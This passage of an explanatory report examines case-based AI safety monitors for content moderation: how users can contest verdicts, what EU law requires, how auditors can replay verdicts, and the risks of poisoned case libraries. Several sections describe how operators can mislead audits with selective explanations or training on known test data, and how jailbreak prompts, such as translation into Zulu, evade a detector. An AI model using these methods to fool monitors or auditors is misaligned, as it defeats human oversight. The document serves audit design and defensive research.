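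**Disagreement among equally good models.** Suppose an operator trains ten versions of a monitor that differ only in arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers used in training. Six versions block the post and four allow it. If the post is unsafe, four versions are wrong, and if it is safe, six are. So at least four in ten are wrong whatever the right answer is. In general,

$$P(\text{wrong}) \;\geq\; \min\{P(\text{block}),\; P(\text{allow})\}$$

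where the probabilities are shares of all the versions that the operator could equally well have used. A 40% chance of error is a strong reason for a human to look again, although it does not show which verdict is right. The operator of a voting monitor could run a similar check by trying other settings that are just as accurate overall. In the worked example, raising one case's threshold was enough to restore the post.

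### Four objections to the cited cases

A user who sees the cited cases can object to them in four ways, each of which needs different information.

| Objection | What the user has to see |
|---|---|
| The operator gave a cited case the wrong label. | the case's full text and context, its label, the rule behind the label, and whether the case voted |
| The new post differs from the case in a way that matters. | the case's full text and context, and the reason for its label |
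| The operator decided a closer case the other way. | cases that the operator did not cite |
| The policy has changed since the operator labelled the case. | the date of the label, and the old and new wording of the policy |

The resident might argue that a case has the wrong label, for example that "Somebody ought to teach that letting agent a lesson" is only a grumble. In the worked example, relabelling that case as safe puts the Mill Street post back up. The same objection to "We know where she parks, see you at six" would not change the verdict, because that case did not vote. A user who cannot see which cases voted may waste a complaint on one that had no effect.

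Even a successful objection may leave the verdict unchanged. If the operator relabels the case, a language model may still block the post. Deleting the case may not help either, since flipping a verdict from one voting monitor took a median of 211 deletions. The operator also has reason to be careful about relabeling, because the case is someone else's post and its new label will affect verdicts on other people's posts.

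The resident could point to a relevant difference from the cited case, that the visit was to deliver a petition. This is a good answer if moderators labelled the cited case unsafe because they thought it threatened a confrontation, but it is irrelevant if the platform bans organising visits to private homes for any purpose. The posts and labels would look the same under either rule.

Finding the relevant difference can take specialist knowledge. Huang and Grote imagine a vegan whom a hospital's model classifies as being at high risk of chronic fatigue, because vegan diets are often low in iron. He has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron, so the usual pattern does not apply to him. To object, he has to know how diet, iron and fatigue are connected. Huang and Grote therefore suggest giving people case workers. Users of a social platform may need less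 help, because the missing fact is often what they meant or what someone else wrote just before.

A voting monitor cannot adjust for this objection by itself, because the objection does not change the post's .91 similarity to the cited case. A reviewer has to override the vote, and the operator can then add the post to the library as a safe case.

A user might contest a verdict by citing a closer case. The monitor has already retrieved the nearest cases by its own measure, so the user will rarely find a closer one by that measure. The user has to argue instead that another case is closer in the ways that matter under the policy, and has to search the library to find it. Posts the user has seen on the platform are a poor substitute, since they may still be up only because nobody has checked them.

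Huang and Grote propose letting people test a limited number of their own variations. The resident could submit "Someone should take our petition to the landlord on Mill Street tonight" and see which cases the monitor retrieves and how it decides. This would also make it harder for the operator to choose the explanation that suits it best. The limit is partly to protect privacy, because repeated queries can reveal sensitive information.

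After a policy change, moderators may miss some of the cases that need new labels. A user who can see that a label is older than a relevant exemption can object on that basis. This objection is probably the easiest for a reviewer to check, since it needs only the dates and the text of the policy.

### When a past decision binds a new one

Most arguments from cases leave the reviewer some freedom, but the reviewer must follow a past decision if the new case is at least as strong for the same outcome. Lawyers call this reasoning *a fortiori*, "with stronger reason". Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues credit the formal version to the philosopher John Horty, who published it in 2011, in their paper *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*.

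In its simplest form, the rule treats each case as a set of factors, each of which favours one side. A past decision for one side binds a new case that has at least all the factors favouring that side and no additional factors against it. For a safety monitor, write $U(c)$ for the factors in case $c$ that favour "unsafe" and $S(c)$ for those that favour "safe". A past case $p$ with the label "unsafe" then binds a new case $n$ if

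$$U(p) \subseteq U(n) \quad \text{and} \quad S(n) \subseteq S(p)$$

The symbol $\subseteq$ means that everything in the set on its left is also in the set on its right. For a past case labeled "safe", $U$ and $S$ change places.

Suppose moderators use four factors. Three favour "unsafe": the post is about an identifiable person (*target*), it urges others to visit that person (*visit*), and it sets a time (*time*). The fourth favours "safe": the post gives a lawful reason for the visit (*purpose*).

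| Post | Factors for unsafe | Factors for safe | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Let's all go round to his house and see how brave he is" | target, visit | none | unsafe |
| "Can someone visit the landlord and ask about the boiler?" | target, visit | purpose | safe |
| "Someone should pay the landlord on Mill Street a visit tonight" | target, visit, time | none | to be decided |

The decision about "his house" binds the Mill Street post, which has both of the earlier post's factors for "unsafe", a third such factor, and none for "safe". A moderator who allowed the Mill Street post would contradict that decision. The decision about the boiler request does not require a "safe" verdict, because the Mill Street post gives no lawful reason for the visit.

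Suppose the post had ended "…a visit tonight to hand in our petition". This adds *purpose*, a factor for "safe" that the post about "his house" lacked, so the earlier decision no longer binds. The boiler request does not bind the new version either, because it did not set a time and the new version does. Moderators may decide either way, and their decision will bind later posts. If the resident had also left out "tonight", the boiler request would have bound the post, and the moderators would have had to allow it.

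This does not settle the dispute over the original post, which never mentioned a petition. Moderators must block the post if they count only what it contains. If they also count earlier messages in the group, and those messages discuss the petition, *purpose* applies and they can allow it. The resident and the platform would then be arguing about what counts as a factor, which is a much more specific disagreement than whether two posts are similar.

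Some factors come in degrees. In *Justification in Case-Based Reasoning*, van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues use the example of judging whether a convict is likely to reoffend, where being younger and having more earlier offences both favour a verdict of "high risk". If an assessor judged a 45-year-old man with four earlier offences to be high risk, that decision requires the same verdict for a 40-year-old man with five. It does not require it for a 50-year-old man with five, because his greater age counts towards a lower risk. Someone could still argue that the extra offence outweighs his age, but an assessor could reasonably disagree.

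In records from COMPAS, a tool used in the United States to predict reoffending, the researchers found that a relatively small number of "landmark" cases determined the outcome of almost all the rest. If a moderation library worked this way, an operator could give users a short list of landmark cases to argue from. But COMPAS records already list factors such as age and earlier offences in a table, whereas someone would first have to identify the factors in each post.

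Past decisions also contradict each other. *Model- and data-agnostic justifications with A Fortiori Case-Based Argumentation* (Peters, Bex and Prakken, 2023) cites experiments in which researchers had to remove 0.32%, 3.20% and 11.35% of the cases in three datasets to make the rest consistent. The paper's own method keeps the conflicting cases but gives preference to those that the rest of the library supports. It can therefore claim only that cases like this usually receive this outcome, not that they always do. A user who finds two conflicting decisions has good grounds for a review, but the conflict does not show which decision was right.

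### Why similarity scores supply no factors

The resident cannot apply this rule to the similarity scores in a monitor like CaseLaw. Van Woerkom and colleagues explain that experts or statistical methods must first order each feature's values by which side they favour. Nobody has done this for the unnamed numbers in an embedding.

A similarity score also doesn't show whether a post is milder or worse than the stored case. A post milder than a stored threat and a post worse than it can both have a similarity of .86 to it. Under the a fortiori rule, the stored decision might bind only the worse post, but in a voting monitor the stored threat adds the same vote to both verdicts.

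An extra detail can even have the wrong effect. Suppose the Mill Street post had ended "and bring hammers", which is another factor for "unsafe". The decision about "his house" would still bind, but the extra words might lower the similarity between the two posts from .91 to .84. The stored case would then fall below its threshold of .85 and no longer count against the more dangerous post. Adding "to hand in our petition" instead might barely change the score, even though it frees moderators from the earlier decision.

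An operator could record factors separately. Moderators could note them when they label a case, or the operator could use embeddings built from yes/no questions, such as those Oda and colleagues developed, and decide which side each answer favours. Users could then argue about the factors, but the factors would explain the verdict only if the monitor used them to decide.

Peters and colleagues accept this limit in their own method, which justifies the predictions of an opaque model. They state that these justifications do not explain the model's actual behaviour. Their software generates an argument in which one side cites a past case and the other points out differences or cites a case with the opposite outcome. The first side can reply that something else makes up for a difference. Because the software generates both sides, an affected user cannot introduce a new fact.

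A justification that is separate from the monitor may still be useful in an appeal. The operator could require its reviewers to name the factors and follow past decisions, whatever caused the original verdict. Abiri describes Meta's Oversight Board, which works somewhat like this. It is a court-like panel that issues reasoned opinions on content moderation and aims to set precedents.

### Do people find case-based explanations fair?

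Two older studies suggest that people may dislike being judged by comparison with a past case. Reuben Binns and colleagues (2018) asked people how just they found automated decisions, such as a refused loan, when the decisions came with different kinds of explanation. People who saw several kinds tended to rate decisions explained by a similar past case as less just. When each person saw only one kind, the kind of explanation made no clear difference. Jonathan Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested explanations of reoffending predictions on about 160 online workers, and case-based explanations again scored poorly on fairness.

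Supporters of case-based monitors can reply that the cases in these studies were not faithful explanations. Researchers had attached similar examples to decisions made in other ways, so the studies did not test systems that decide by comparing cases.

The reply is correct about what the studies tested, but it probably does not explain the ratings. Participants could not tell whether a cited case had affected the decision, so they would probably have reacted in much the same way to one that had. People may object to the comparison itself, since it can seem arbitrary to refuse someone a loan because another customer failed to repay.

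A low fairness rating also does not always mean that the explanation failed. If a decision rests on a weak comparison, an explanation that makes people think the decision is unfair gives them a reason to contest it. Neither study measured whether people could use the explanations to get a wrong decision reversed.

### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act is the most relevant law for moderation. Article 17 normally requires a hosting service that restricts a user's content to give that user a statement of reasons. The statement must include the facts the service relied on, any use of automated means, the legal ground or contractual rule, and why the content breaks it. It must also be specific enough for the user to make effective use of the available remedies. Showing the user four similar posts would not meet this duty by itself, because the posts don't state the rule.

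Article 20 requires online platforms, except small ones, to accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after a decision. A platform must reverse its decision if the complaint gives sufficient grounds, and it must not decide complaints by automated means alone. The resident can therefore get a review without evidence, and the cited cases mainly help in winning it. Under Article 21, users can also take the dispute to a certified outside body, but its decision does not bind the platform. These duties concern content that a service hosts for its users, so they might not cover a chatbot's refusal to answer.

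Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, covers fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Where the law permits such decisions, the affected person generally has the right to have a human intervene, to express a point of view and to contest the decision. Blocking one post in a neighbourhood group probably does not have a significant enough effect, but closing an account that someone relies on for income might.

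The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2025 that people subject to such decisions have "a genuine right to an explanation", mainly so that they can contest the decision (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025, *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*). In the same judgment, the court suggested that it could be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual rather than a comparison with past cases. Freiesleben and colleagues interpret the GDPR as already giving people a right to the kinds of evidence their paper proposes, including the chance to test other inputs, but they don't present this as settled law.

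*Article 86* of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation makes a decision that significantly affects them, based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. They can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

A July 2026 amendment to the Act, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), complicates the date from which people can use this right. Most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, but the rules for the high-risk systems listed in its Annex III will not apply until 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The law firm Cuatrecasas specifies in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of chapter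 III. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and another law firm, Steptoe, notes in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) that the amendments leave the dates of other obligations unchanged.

Article 86 therefore appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, but it may have little effect before December 2027 because the postponed sections include the rules that classify a system as high-risk.

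Most content moderation falls outside Article 86. Annex III covers areas such as biometrics, education, employment and border control, and Reed Smith, in *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* (2026), confirms that the amendments added no new uses. A monitor that checks for cheating in exams or evaluates employees' behaviour could be covered, but a filter on a neighbourhood group would not be.

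None of these laws requires an operator to show similar cases, and they are unclear on whether an explanation must be faithful. Metikoš and van Domselaar, who study the use of AI in courts, consider it an open question whether a plausible approximation satisfies the GDPR and the AI Act. The Digital Services Act is stricter in one respect, since the statement of reasons must give the facts the platform relied on. A platform might well breach that duty if it found four similar posts after the verdict and presented them as the reason for it.

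## What can an auditor check, and could the operator mislead the audit?

An auditor can check whether stored cases produced a particular verdict, whether the case library is sound, and how well the monitor handles new posts. An operator that supplies all the evidence could mislead the auditor on each of these. Dated records, the auditor's own searches, and tests the operator cannot recognise make this much harder.

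| Audit | Access it needs | Faults it can find | Faults it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying single verdicts | saved records, the library as it stood at the time, the same software | cases left out of the explanation, cited cases that did not vote, miscounted votes | wrong labels, because the replay counts them again |
| Examining the library | every stored case with its label, threshold and history, and each version of the policy | wrong or outdated labels, gaps, near-duplicates, unequal numbers of cases per label | a monitor that does not follow its cases |
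| Testing behaviour | permission to submit posts and see the verdicts | missed violations, harmless posts blocked, inconsistent treatment of similar posts | the cause of a mistake |

### Replaying a verdict

To replay a verdict, the auditor runs the same post through the same version of the monitor, with the library as it stood at the time. If a voting monitor then retrieves different cases or reaches a different verdict, either the record is incomplete or something has changed. For the Mill Street post, a full record would contain:

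| Part of the record | What the operator has to save |
|---|---|
| The item | the whole post, with any images, video or earlier messages that the monitor used |
| The monitor's description of it | the extracted fields and the embedding |
| The retrieved cases | the text, similarity and threshold of every case, including those that did not vote |
| Their labels | each label at the time of the verdict, its date, who assigned it, and any earlier labels |
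| The decision | the votes, any tie-break, the verdict, and any change by a reviewer |
| Versions | the extraction model, embedding model, search index, voting rule and policy |

The record must include the cases that did not vote, such as "We know where she parks, see you at six", so that the auditor can check whether the monitor applied their thresholds correctly.

A label's date shows which policy it follows, and its author shows whether a person assigned it. Lu and colleagues' format for CaseLaw's stored cases includes neither, although they do keep versions of label revisions and lists of the affected cases.

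At least one commercial product already records much of this. In Moderation API's *Casebook*, a tool for moderation teams, each case shows who made the decision, when, and how many later items it has settled. Moderation API's *How the casebook rules* says that every ruling comes with the closest cases and how similar each one is. The tool's test page marks cases that did not count and gives the reason.

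A copy of the stored cases may not be enough to reproduce a search. Large libraries often use an approximate search, which follows links between similar cases instead of comparing the new post with every case. In HNSW, a widely used method, the links depend on the order in which the software added the cases. *ContextNest* (2026) reports a test in which researchers repeatedly rebuilt an HNSW index of 1,060 documents, adding them in different orders. The results varied for 40 of 50 queries, and for the query that varied most, the retrieved sets overlapped by 21% on average.

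*On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems* (2025) found that several search methods, including HNSW, gave perfectly repeatable results when the researchers controlled how they built the index. The operator should therefore save the index. With only 40,000 cases, an auditor can also compare the post with each one to check whether the approximate search missed a closer case.

If a language model gives the verdict, the record must also include the model's settings and the full prompt, with the cases in their original order. Because the model's answers can vary, the auditor has to run the replay several times to see whether the recorded verdict is a common result.

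### Examining the case library

An auditor cannot tell from replays whether the stored labels are correct. To find wrong labels, the auditor can ask independent moderators to relabel a random sample without seeing the existing labels. CaseLaw has a similar check of its own, in which twenty senior moderators label the first cases in five rounds and a random tenth of the labels in each round go through double-blind review. The operator accepts a batch only if agreement exceeds 95%.

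This standard is fairly strict, but with 5% disagreement in a library of 40,000 cases, another moderator would still have labelled about 2,000 of them differently. High agreement also does not prove that the labels are right, since moderators who all learned the same misreading of the policy would agree with each other. An outside auditor should therefore bring its own moderators.

Cases added to CaseLaw's library later may get less human review. The system collects posts from daily operation in a separate log, and moderators check a sample. If they agree with at least 95% of the sampled labels, the whole batch can enter the library. The unsampled labels seem to come from the monitor's own verdicts. If so, cases that no person has judged can influence new verdicts, and the monitor's mistakes can lead it to make similar ones.

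Moderation API has a stricter rule that only human decisions become cases. However, customers can also import rulings from another tool, and the rule does not ensure that a person made them.

A random sample may miss the labels that matter most, so the auditor should also check the cases that have counted toward the most decisions. The auditor should also look for very similar cases with opposite labels, because one of the labels may be wrong. Moderation API's software counts such disagreements and applies neither ruling to similar content until someone resolves the conflict.

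Gaps in the library are harder to find because the auditor has to look for missing cases. CaseLaw sends a post to a human if no stored case qualifies to vote, so a topic with many such referrals probably has too few cases. But a gap does not always lead to a referral. If the library held no posts about tenants' petitions, a petition might still resemble threats against landlords closely enough for those cases to vote on it. The auditor therefore needs a sample of recent posts from the platform to find topics that are common there but rare in the library.

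Near-duplicates can let one moderator's mistake decide a verdict. If nine of 16 voting cases are slightly different copies of one mislabelled post, they outvote the other seven. An auditor can group the near-duplicates, recount past verdicts with one vote per group, and see how many change.

Unequal numbers of cases per label also distort the vote, because a common label can win through numbers alone. Lu and colleagues measured how much damage both faults do at different levels:

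| Library of 40,000 cases | Average F1 | Recall for the worst-recognised label |
|---|---|---|
| balanced, no near-duplicates | 83.8% | 76.6% |
| most common label twice as frequent as the rarest | 81.8% | 71.9% |
| most common label four times as frequent as the rarest | 76.5% | 63.7% |
| a quarter of the cases near-duplicates | 81.8% | not reported |
| half of the cases near-duplicates | 76.3% | not reported |

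Small faults in the library do little harm on average, so an auditor need not demand a perfect one. But the imbalance harmed one label's results about twice as much as the average, so the auditor should check each label's results separately.

Lu and colleagues advise operators to balance the labels as they add cases and to prefer cases that show something new. An auditor should also count the labels within each topic. A library can have equal numbers of safe and unsafe cases overall while nearly every case about landlords is labeled unsafe, and a harmless post about a landlord would be unlikely to be judged safe.

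After a policy change, CaseLaw's moderators search for the affected cases by similarity to example posts and by keyword. Any case they miss keeps its outdated label. An auditor can repeat these searches with different examples and keywords, then check cases whose labels are older than the change. If a revision affected a fifth of a library of 40,000, as in Lu and colleagues' experiment, missing one affected case in ten would leave 800 outdated labels.

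### Testing the monitor on the auditor's own posts

An auditor can also test the monitor without using the explanations, by submitting its own posts. It needs independent moderators to judge those posts under the current policy so it can count missed violations and wrongly blocked posts. It can also submit pairs that should get the same verdict, such as the Mill Street post in standard English and in dialect, or pairs that should get different verdicts, such as the original post and "Nobody should pay the landlord a visit tonight".

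These tests measure what users experience, but do not show why the monitor made a mistake. If the monitor blocks the "Nobody" version, the auditor needs the retrieved cases to tell whether the cause is a wrong label or an embedding that misses the negation. With a copy of the monitor and its library, the auditor could also run the relabelling and removal tests.

Correct explanations can reduce the number of queries this kind of testing needs. *XAudit* (2022) found a significant reduction in its experiments. It left open what happens when explanations are approximate or wrong.

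### Why an operator's own explanation is weak evidence

An operator often benefits from making a verdict look better justified than it was. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a bank that refuses a loan. The applicant might use a true explanation to prove discrimination in court, so the bank has an incentive to give an explanation that nobody can contest. A platform facing a complaint about a blocked post has a similar incentive.

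The easiest way for an operator to mislead is to choose which cases to show. In a library of 40,000 cases, it could probably find four unsafe posts that resemble almost any blocked post, whether or not the monitor used them in its decision. It could also leave out any case that counted toward a "safe" verdict. The user could not detect either choice.

Other kinds of example-based explanation can also be manipulated. Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, found that whoever trains a model can manipulate its influence estimates with little loss of accuracy. *Birds look like cars* shows that someone with full access to an image classifier can alter the prototypes it displays.

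Outsiders cannot easily expose a false explanation by sending the monitor more posts. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* considers users or auditors who pool the monitor's answers and check them for contradictions. It proves that they may need an impractically large number of verdicts and explanations, particularly when each item is represented by many numbers, as in an embedding.

An operator can also behave differently while an auditor is watching. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's public library of advertisements. Reuters reported that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, ran the same searches itself, and deleted what it found, so the regulators' searches made the problem look smaller than it was.

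### Fixed records and hidden tests

The operator can prevent doubts about later changes to its records by publishing a commitment each time the library changes. A commitment is a short code computed from the library's contents. It does not reveal the contents, but the operator cannot later produce a different library that matches it. If the commitment also covers the thresholds and the dated labels, the operator cannot rewrite those undetected after a complaint.

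A commitment to a library does not show that the live monitor used it. An operator could commit to two versions and show the auditor the cleaner one. A public log that allows only one current version at a time would make this harder. The auditor should also compare the committed library with the cases that users received when the monitor blocked them.

An auditor who has the committed library and the same software can repeat the search for any verdict and check whether the operator showed the cases it returns. This is the most direct way to detect selective explanations. The auditor should pick the verdicts at random, because the operator could otherwise offer only verdicts with good support.

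Tests on new posts need a different defence, because even a few false answers can change the result. Godinot and colleagues consider audits that compare how often a model gives a certain verdict to two groups. Suppose an auditor submits 400 harmless posts, half of them in dialect. If the gap between the two blocking rates exceeds the audit's limit by one percentage point, the operator can pass by changing two verdicts.

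The auditor can include check items, which are posts whose usual verdict it already knows, for example because it submitted them earlier from an ordinary account. If the operator falsifies $m$ of $n$ answers and the audit contains $k$ check items, the chance of catching it is

$$P(\text{detected}) = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{q\,m}{n}\right)^{k}$$

where $q$ is the probability that the operator cannot tell a check item from the other posts. With 20 perfectly disguised check items among 400 posts, the auditor would detect two false answers only 9.5% of the time, but 40 false answers 88% of the time. Check items therefore work well only against an operator that has to falsify many answers.

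Godinot and colleagues designed their method to make an operator falsify more answers to conceal the same unfairness. The operator must give verdicts on a much larger set of posts, and the auditor retrieves only the answers it wants, using a cryptographic technique that hides its choices from the operator. The operator therefore has to falsify answers across the whole set, which makes detection more likely.

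The timing of the test also matters. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that an operator who knows the audit data in advance can choose its training data to pass. One model in the paper passed an accuracy audit with over 99%, but was less than 30% accurate on fresh data of the same kind. The cryptography worked correctly, because the operator had not swapped the model or altered the training procedure. Six of the nine published audit methods examined were at least partly vulnerable.

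Cheating in this way would be even simpler with a voting monitor, because the operator could add several correctly labeled near-copies of each audit post to the library so that they won the vote. Luck and colleagues propose testing on data independent of the model and its training. For a voting monitor, the operator would commit to the software and the library before the auditor drew fresh posts. The auditor should not reuse those posts, since the operator may have learned them during the audit.

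### Proof that an explanation was computed as claimed

Operators may refuse to hand over a model or a library because it is confidential. A zero-knowledge proof lets them show that they did a calculation correctly without revealing the private data behind it. ExpProof applies such proofs to LIME, which estimates each feature's influence from the model's verdicts on randomly changed versions of the item.

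The operator first commits to its model, then returns a verdict, an explanation and a proof for each request. The explanation relies on random changes, so an operator might keep drawing new ones until the explanation looked harmless. To prevent this, Yadav and colleagues combine a secret number the operator has fixed in advance with one the customer sends, so neither side can control the result.

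With standard LIME and small neural networks (two layers of 16 units), creating a proof took up to 1.5 minutes and checking it took 0.12 seconds. A valid proof shows that the committed model gave the verdict and that the operator correctly applied the agreed explanation method to that model. It does not show that the method is faithful, and it cannot rule out that the operator trained the model to produce innocent-looking explanations for biased verdicts.

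Yadav and colleagues note that ruling this out would require a proof of how the operator trained the model. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes one such system, ZkAudit, in which a developer commits to the training data and the model and proves that the model was trained on that data. Auditors can then request further tests on the committed data. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) addresses proofs of training for large language models. But even a perfect proof of training would not show that moderators had labelled the data correctly.

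For monitors that decide by stored cases, proofs of the search are more relevant. Dasgupta and colleagues pointed out that, without the whole library, a person cannot easily check that a cited case is the nearest one. *V3DB* (Qiu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check the search without revealing the library. The operator commits to each version of its library. If someone challenges a result, the operator produces a proof that the retrieved cases are exactly what the published search procedure returns from the committed version.

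The operator creates a proof only when someone asks, so it could limit proofs to appeals and audits. For an index with room for 65,536 items, a proof took 24 seconds and about 447 gibibytes of memory to create, but only 11 milliseconds to check. *Atlas* (Avramov, Lycklama and colleagues, 2026) made such proofs practical for HNSW. The system took 0.8 seconds per query with a million items and 2.0 seconds with 100 million.

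Both systems prove an approximate search, so the retrieved cases may not be the nearest even when the proof is valid. In a test of V3DB with a million items, the true nearest neighbour came first for only about half the queries, even in the more accurate configuration. Atlas can exceed 90% on all six of its test datasets. However, Avramov and colleagues treat whether the index is well formed as a separate question. An operator could therefore leave out the links that lead to an inconvenient safe case, and the proof would still be valid.

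Qiu and colleagues also leave three tasks outside V3DB: proving that the operator computed the post's embedding correctly, determining which committed version is current, and forcing the operator to answer a challenge. For CaseLaw, a proof of the search would therefore not cover NoteCap's extraction step, which comes before the search.

A separate proof could cover that step in principle. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) describes how a bank could prove to an auditor that a credit score came from its declared, approved model. This would probably be much harder for NoteCap because it processes text, images and video. Neither proof would establish whether a stored label was right or a threshold sensible.

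An auditor with a legal right to inspect the library may therefore have little use for a proof of the search, because it can repeat the search and examine the labels itself. The proof would be more useful to the resident of Mill Street, who will probably never see the library. It could show that the operator had not picked the cited cases by hand, if the operator had published its commitment before the dispute began.

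## What are the risks of collecting and showing stored cases?

A wrong case in the collection can cause wrong verdicts on every similar item until someone finds it. Showing cases can expose other people's data, repeat harmful material and help people evade the monitor. Operators can reduce these risks, but checking new cases slows corrections, and hiding parts of a case can make an explanation less faithful.

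### How far one wrong entry reaches

A wrong label takes effect as quickly as a correction, within minutes to hours for Class-RAG, because the monitor uses all labels the same way. Moderators can introduce wrong labels, but outsiders can also influence the library, by accident or on purpose, if an operator adds cases from user reports or from the monitor's own verdicts.

One wrongly stored case can cause many wrong removals, as happened with Meta's Media Matching Service banks. These banks store images that reviewers have judged, and Meta can use them to remove identical copies automatically. According to the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), a reviewer mistakenly added a cartoon to a bank for criminal organisations. The cartoon showed police officers beating someone. In January 2022, Meta removed a copy that a user had posted 16 months earlier. Users won 210 of their 215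 appeals against removals of the cartoon, but it stayed in the bank.

Meta already required two reviewers to agree before an image could enter this bank, and the successful appeals had triggered an alert to an engineering team, but the cartoon was still there a month later. The Oversight Board recommended rechecking any entry that users often appeal successfully, limiting the time this takes, and publishing error rates. Meta said in its response, *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, that it was building ways to flag such entries and testing a "hygiene sweep" based on appeals.

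A wrong case in a voting monitor can affect more posts than a wrong image in a bank, because it also votes on posts that only resemble it. But it is usually one of several votes, whereas a single match in the bank is enough to decide the outcome. In a monitor like CaseLaw, a wrong case is most dangerous when few others qualify to vote, because it may then decide the verdict alone.

### Checking cases before and after they enter

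One safeguard is to keep new cases out of use until they pass a check. *Immunity Memory-Based Jailbreak Detection* (Leng, Zhang and Zhang, 2025) describes a detector for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a language model's safety training. The detector compares the model's internal numbers for a new prompt with those stored for earlier attacks and harmless prompts. One AI agent then drafts a response, and another checks whether answering or refusing was right. The prompt goes into a short-term memory that the detector does not search. Only new kinds of attack and high-quality examples move to long-term memory, where they can affect later verdicts.

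Detection improved over ten rounds of attacks when the memory could grow, but stayed flat when it could not. That result covers the whole memory, so it does not show how many wrong entries the waiting period kept out. The check also depends on the system's own judgement. With Llama 2 as the protected model, the system recognised only 19% of harmful requests translated into Zulu. If it promoted the rest to long-term memory as harmless examples, similar attacks would become harder to detect. An operator therefore needs a check that does not rely on the monitor, such as a second moderator who cannot see the first label.

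LiSA, the guardrail that learns from users' reports, waits for five reports in favour of a broad policy, and for more if any disagree. Kim and colleagues calculate that it takes roughly seven supporting reports if one disagrees, and 15 if five do. They tested the system by reversing the labels on a random share of reports, and compared it with two other kinds of memory:

| What the guardrail stores | F1, correct labels | F1, 10% reversed | F1, 20% reversed |
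|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| individual corrected cases | 0.891 | 0.878 | 0.863 |
| broad policies, used at once | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.857 |
| LiSA's policies and narrower rules | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.917 |

Wrong labels lowered scores least for individual cases, probably because a wrong case affects only similar items, while a wrong policy can affect many. LiSA still scored highest. With 20% of labels reversed, it scored only 0.854 when it used every broad policy without waiting, so waiting clearly helped.

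Waiting for agreement works less well if many reports are wrong in the same way. The reversed labels were random, but Kim and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes in real reports may be systematic or related. People who shared a misunderstanding, or who coordinated, could supply the agreement LiSA requires. LiSA's narrower rules don't require that agreement, so one wrong report alongside a similar correct one can be enough to create a rule. However, the model's prompt does include the number of reports that support and contradict each rule.

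MemGuard, by contrast, keeps evidence about a record's reliability after admitting it. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *MemGuard*, designed it for AI agents that learn from past tasks, such as fixing software, so its records are lessons instead of moderated posts. It works in four steps:

1. A language model, the verifier, scores a finished task on four criteria, including whether the agent completed it and whether the evidence supports the result.
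2. If the scores are borderline or inconsistent, the verifier checks the task again with a focus on evidence and on risk.
3. A lesson becomes active only if its overall score is at least 0.70 and the system's confidence is at least 0.60. Otherwise the system rejects it, holds it as provisional or keeps it as a warning.
4. The scores stay with the lesson and affect how the system ranks it, resolves conflicts with other lessons and eventually retires it.

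The researchers checked 800 of the verifier's decisions by hand and found 60 in which it had wrongly accepted a task. MemGuard's other checks kept 38 of these out of active use. The system later retrieved 18 of the remaining 22. Twelve influenced an agent's action, and the researchers linked six to a later failure.

In another test, Wang and colleagues corrupted 30% of the verifier's labels at random. MemGuard lost 0.3 to 2.6 percentage points less than a version that used the scores only to admit lessons. Keeping the evidence helped somewhat, but they say it doesn't guarantee protection against systematic or hostile errors.

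A safety monitor could keep similar evidence with each case: how many moderators agreed on its label, how many verdicts it has voted on, and how many of those verdicts reviewers later reversed. If a case had a record like the cartoon's, where 98% of appeals succeeded, the monitor could automatically stop counting its vote until someone checked it. The operator would also have to rerun the verdicts that the case had affected. Meta reversed the remaining removals of the cartoon, and the resulting penalties, only after the Board took up the matter.

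Suspending a case can also cause mistakes. Without the boiler request's "safe" vote, the monitor might flag similar harmless posts. Before suspending or adding a case, an operator can rerun recent posts with that change to see which verdicts would differ. This takes time, so urgent corrections may need a faster route, with a full check soon afterwards.

### What a displayed case can reveal

Stored posts about disputes often identify people. The line "We know where she parks, see you at six" might come from a post that named the woman. If the operator showed the full post to the resident of Mill Street, it would reveal the woman's name to a stranger and repeat a threat against her.

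Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, provide early evidence on explanations that display training records. They trained simple classifiers on census records, hospital records, and photographs of dogs and fish. Each explanation showed the training records that had most influenced the verdict. When the researchers submitted a record from the training set, the explanation often included that same record:

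| Data | One record shown | Five shown | Ten shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 10% | 21% | 28% |
| Hospital | 33% | 63% | 75% |
| Dogs and fish | 16% | 24% | 28% |

Someone who already had a patient's details could therefore confirm that the hospital's data included that patient. Some small groups were at greater risk. With five records shown, the explanations revealed every child under ten in the hospital data, although these children made up only 0.2% of it. But Black people in the census data were revealed at a lower rate than average.

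Repeated queries could reveal much more. When the researchers chose queries systematically, they recovered 99.4% of the dog and fish records but under 5% of the census and hospital records. Random inputs revealed little, but realistic ones revealed significant portions of the data, and most posts on a moderation platform are realistic.

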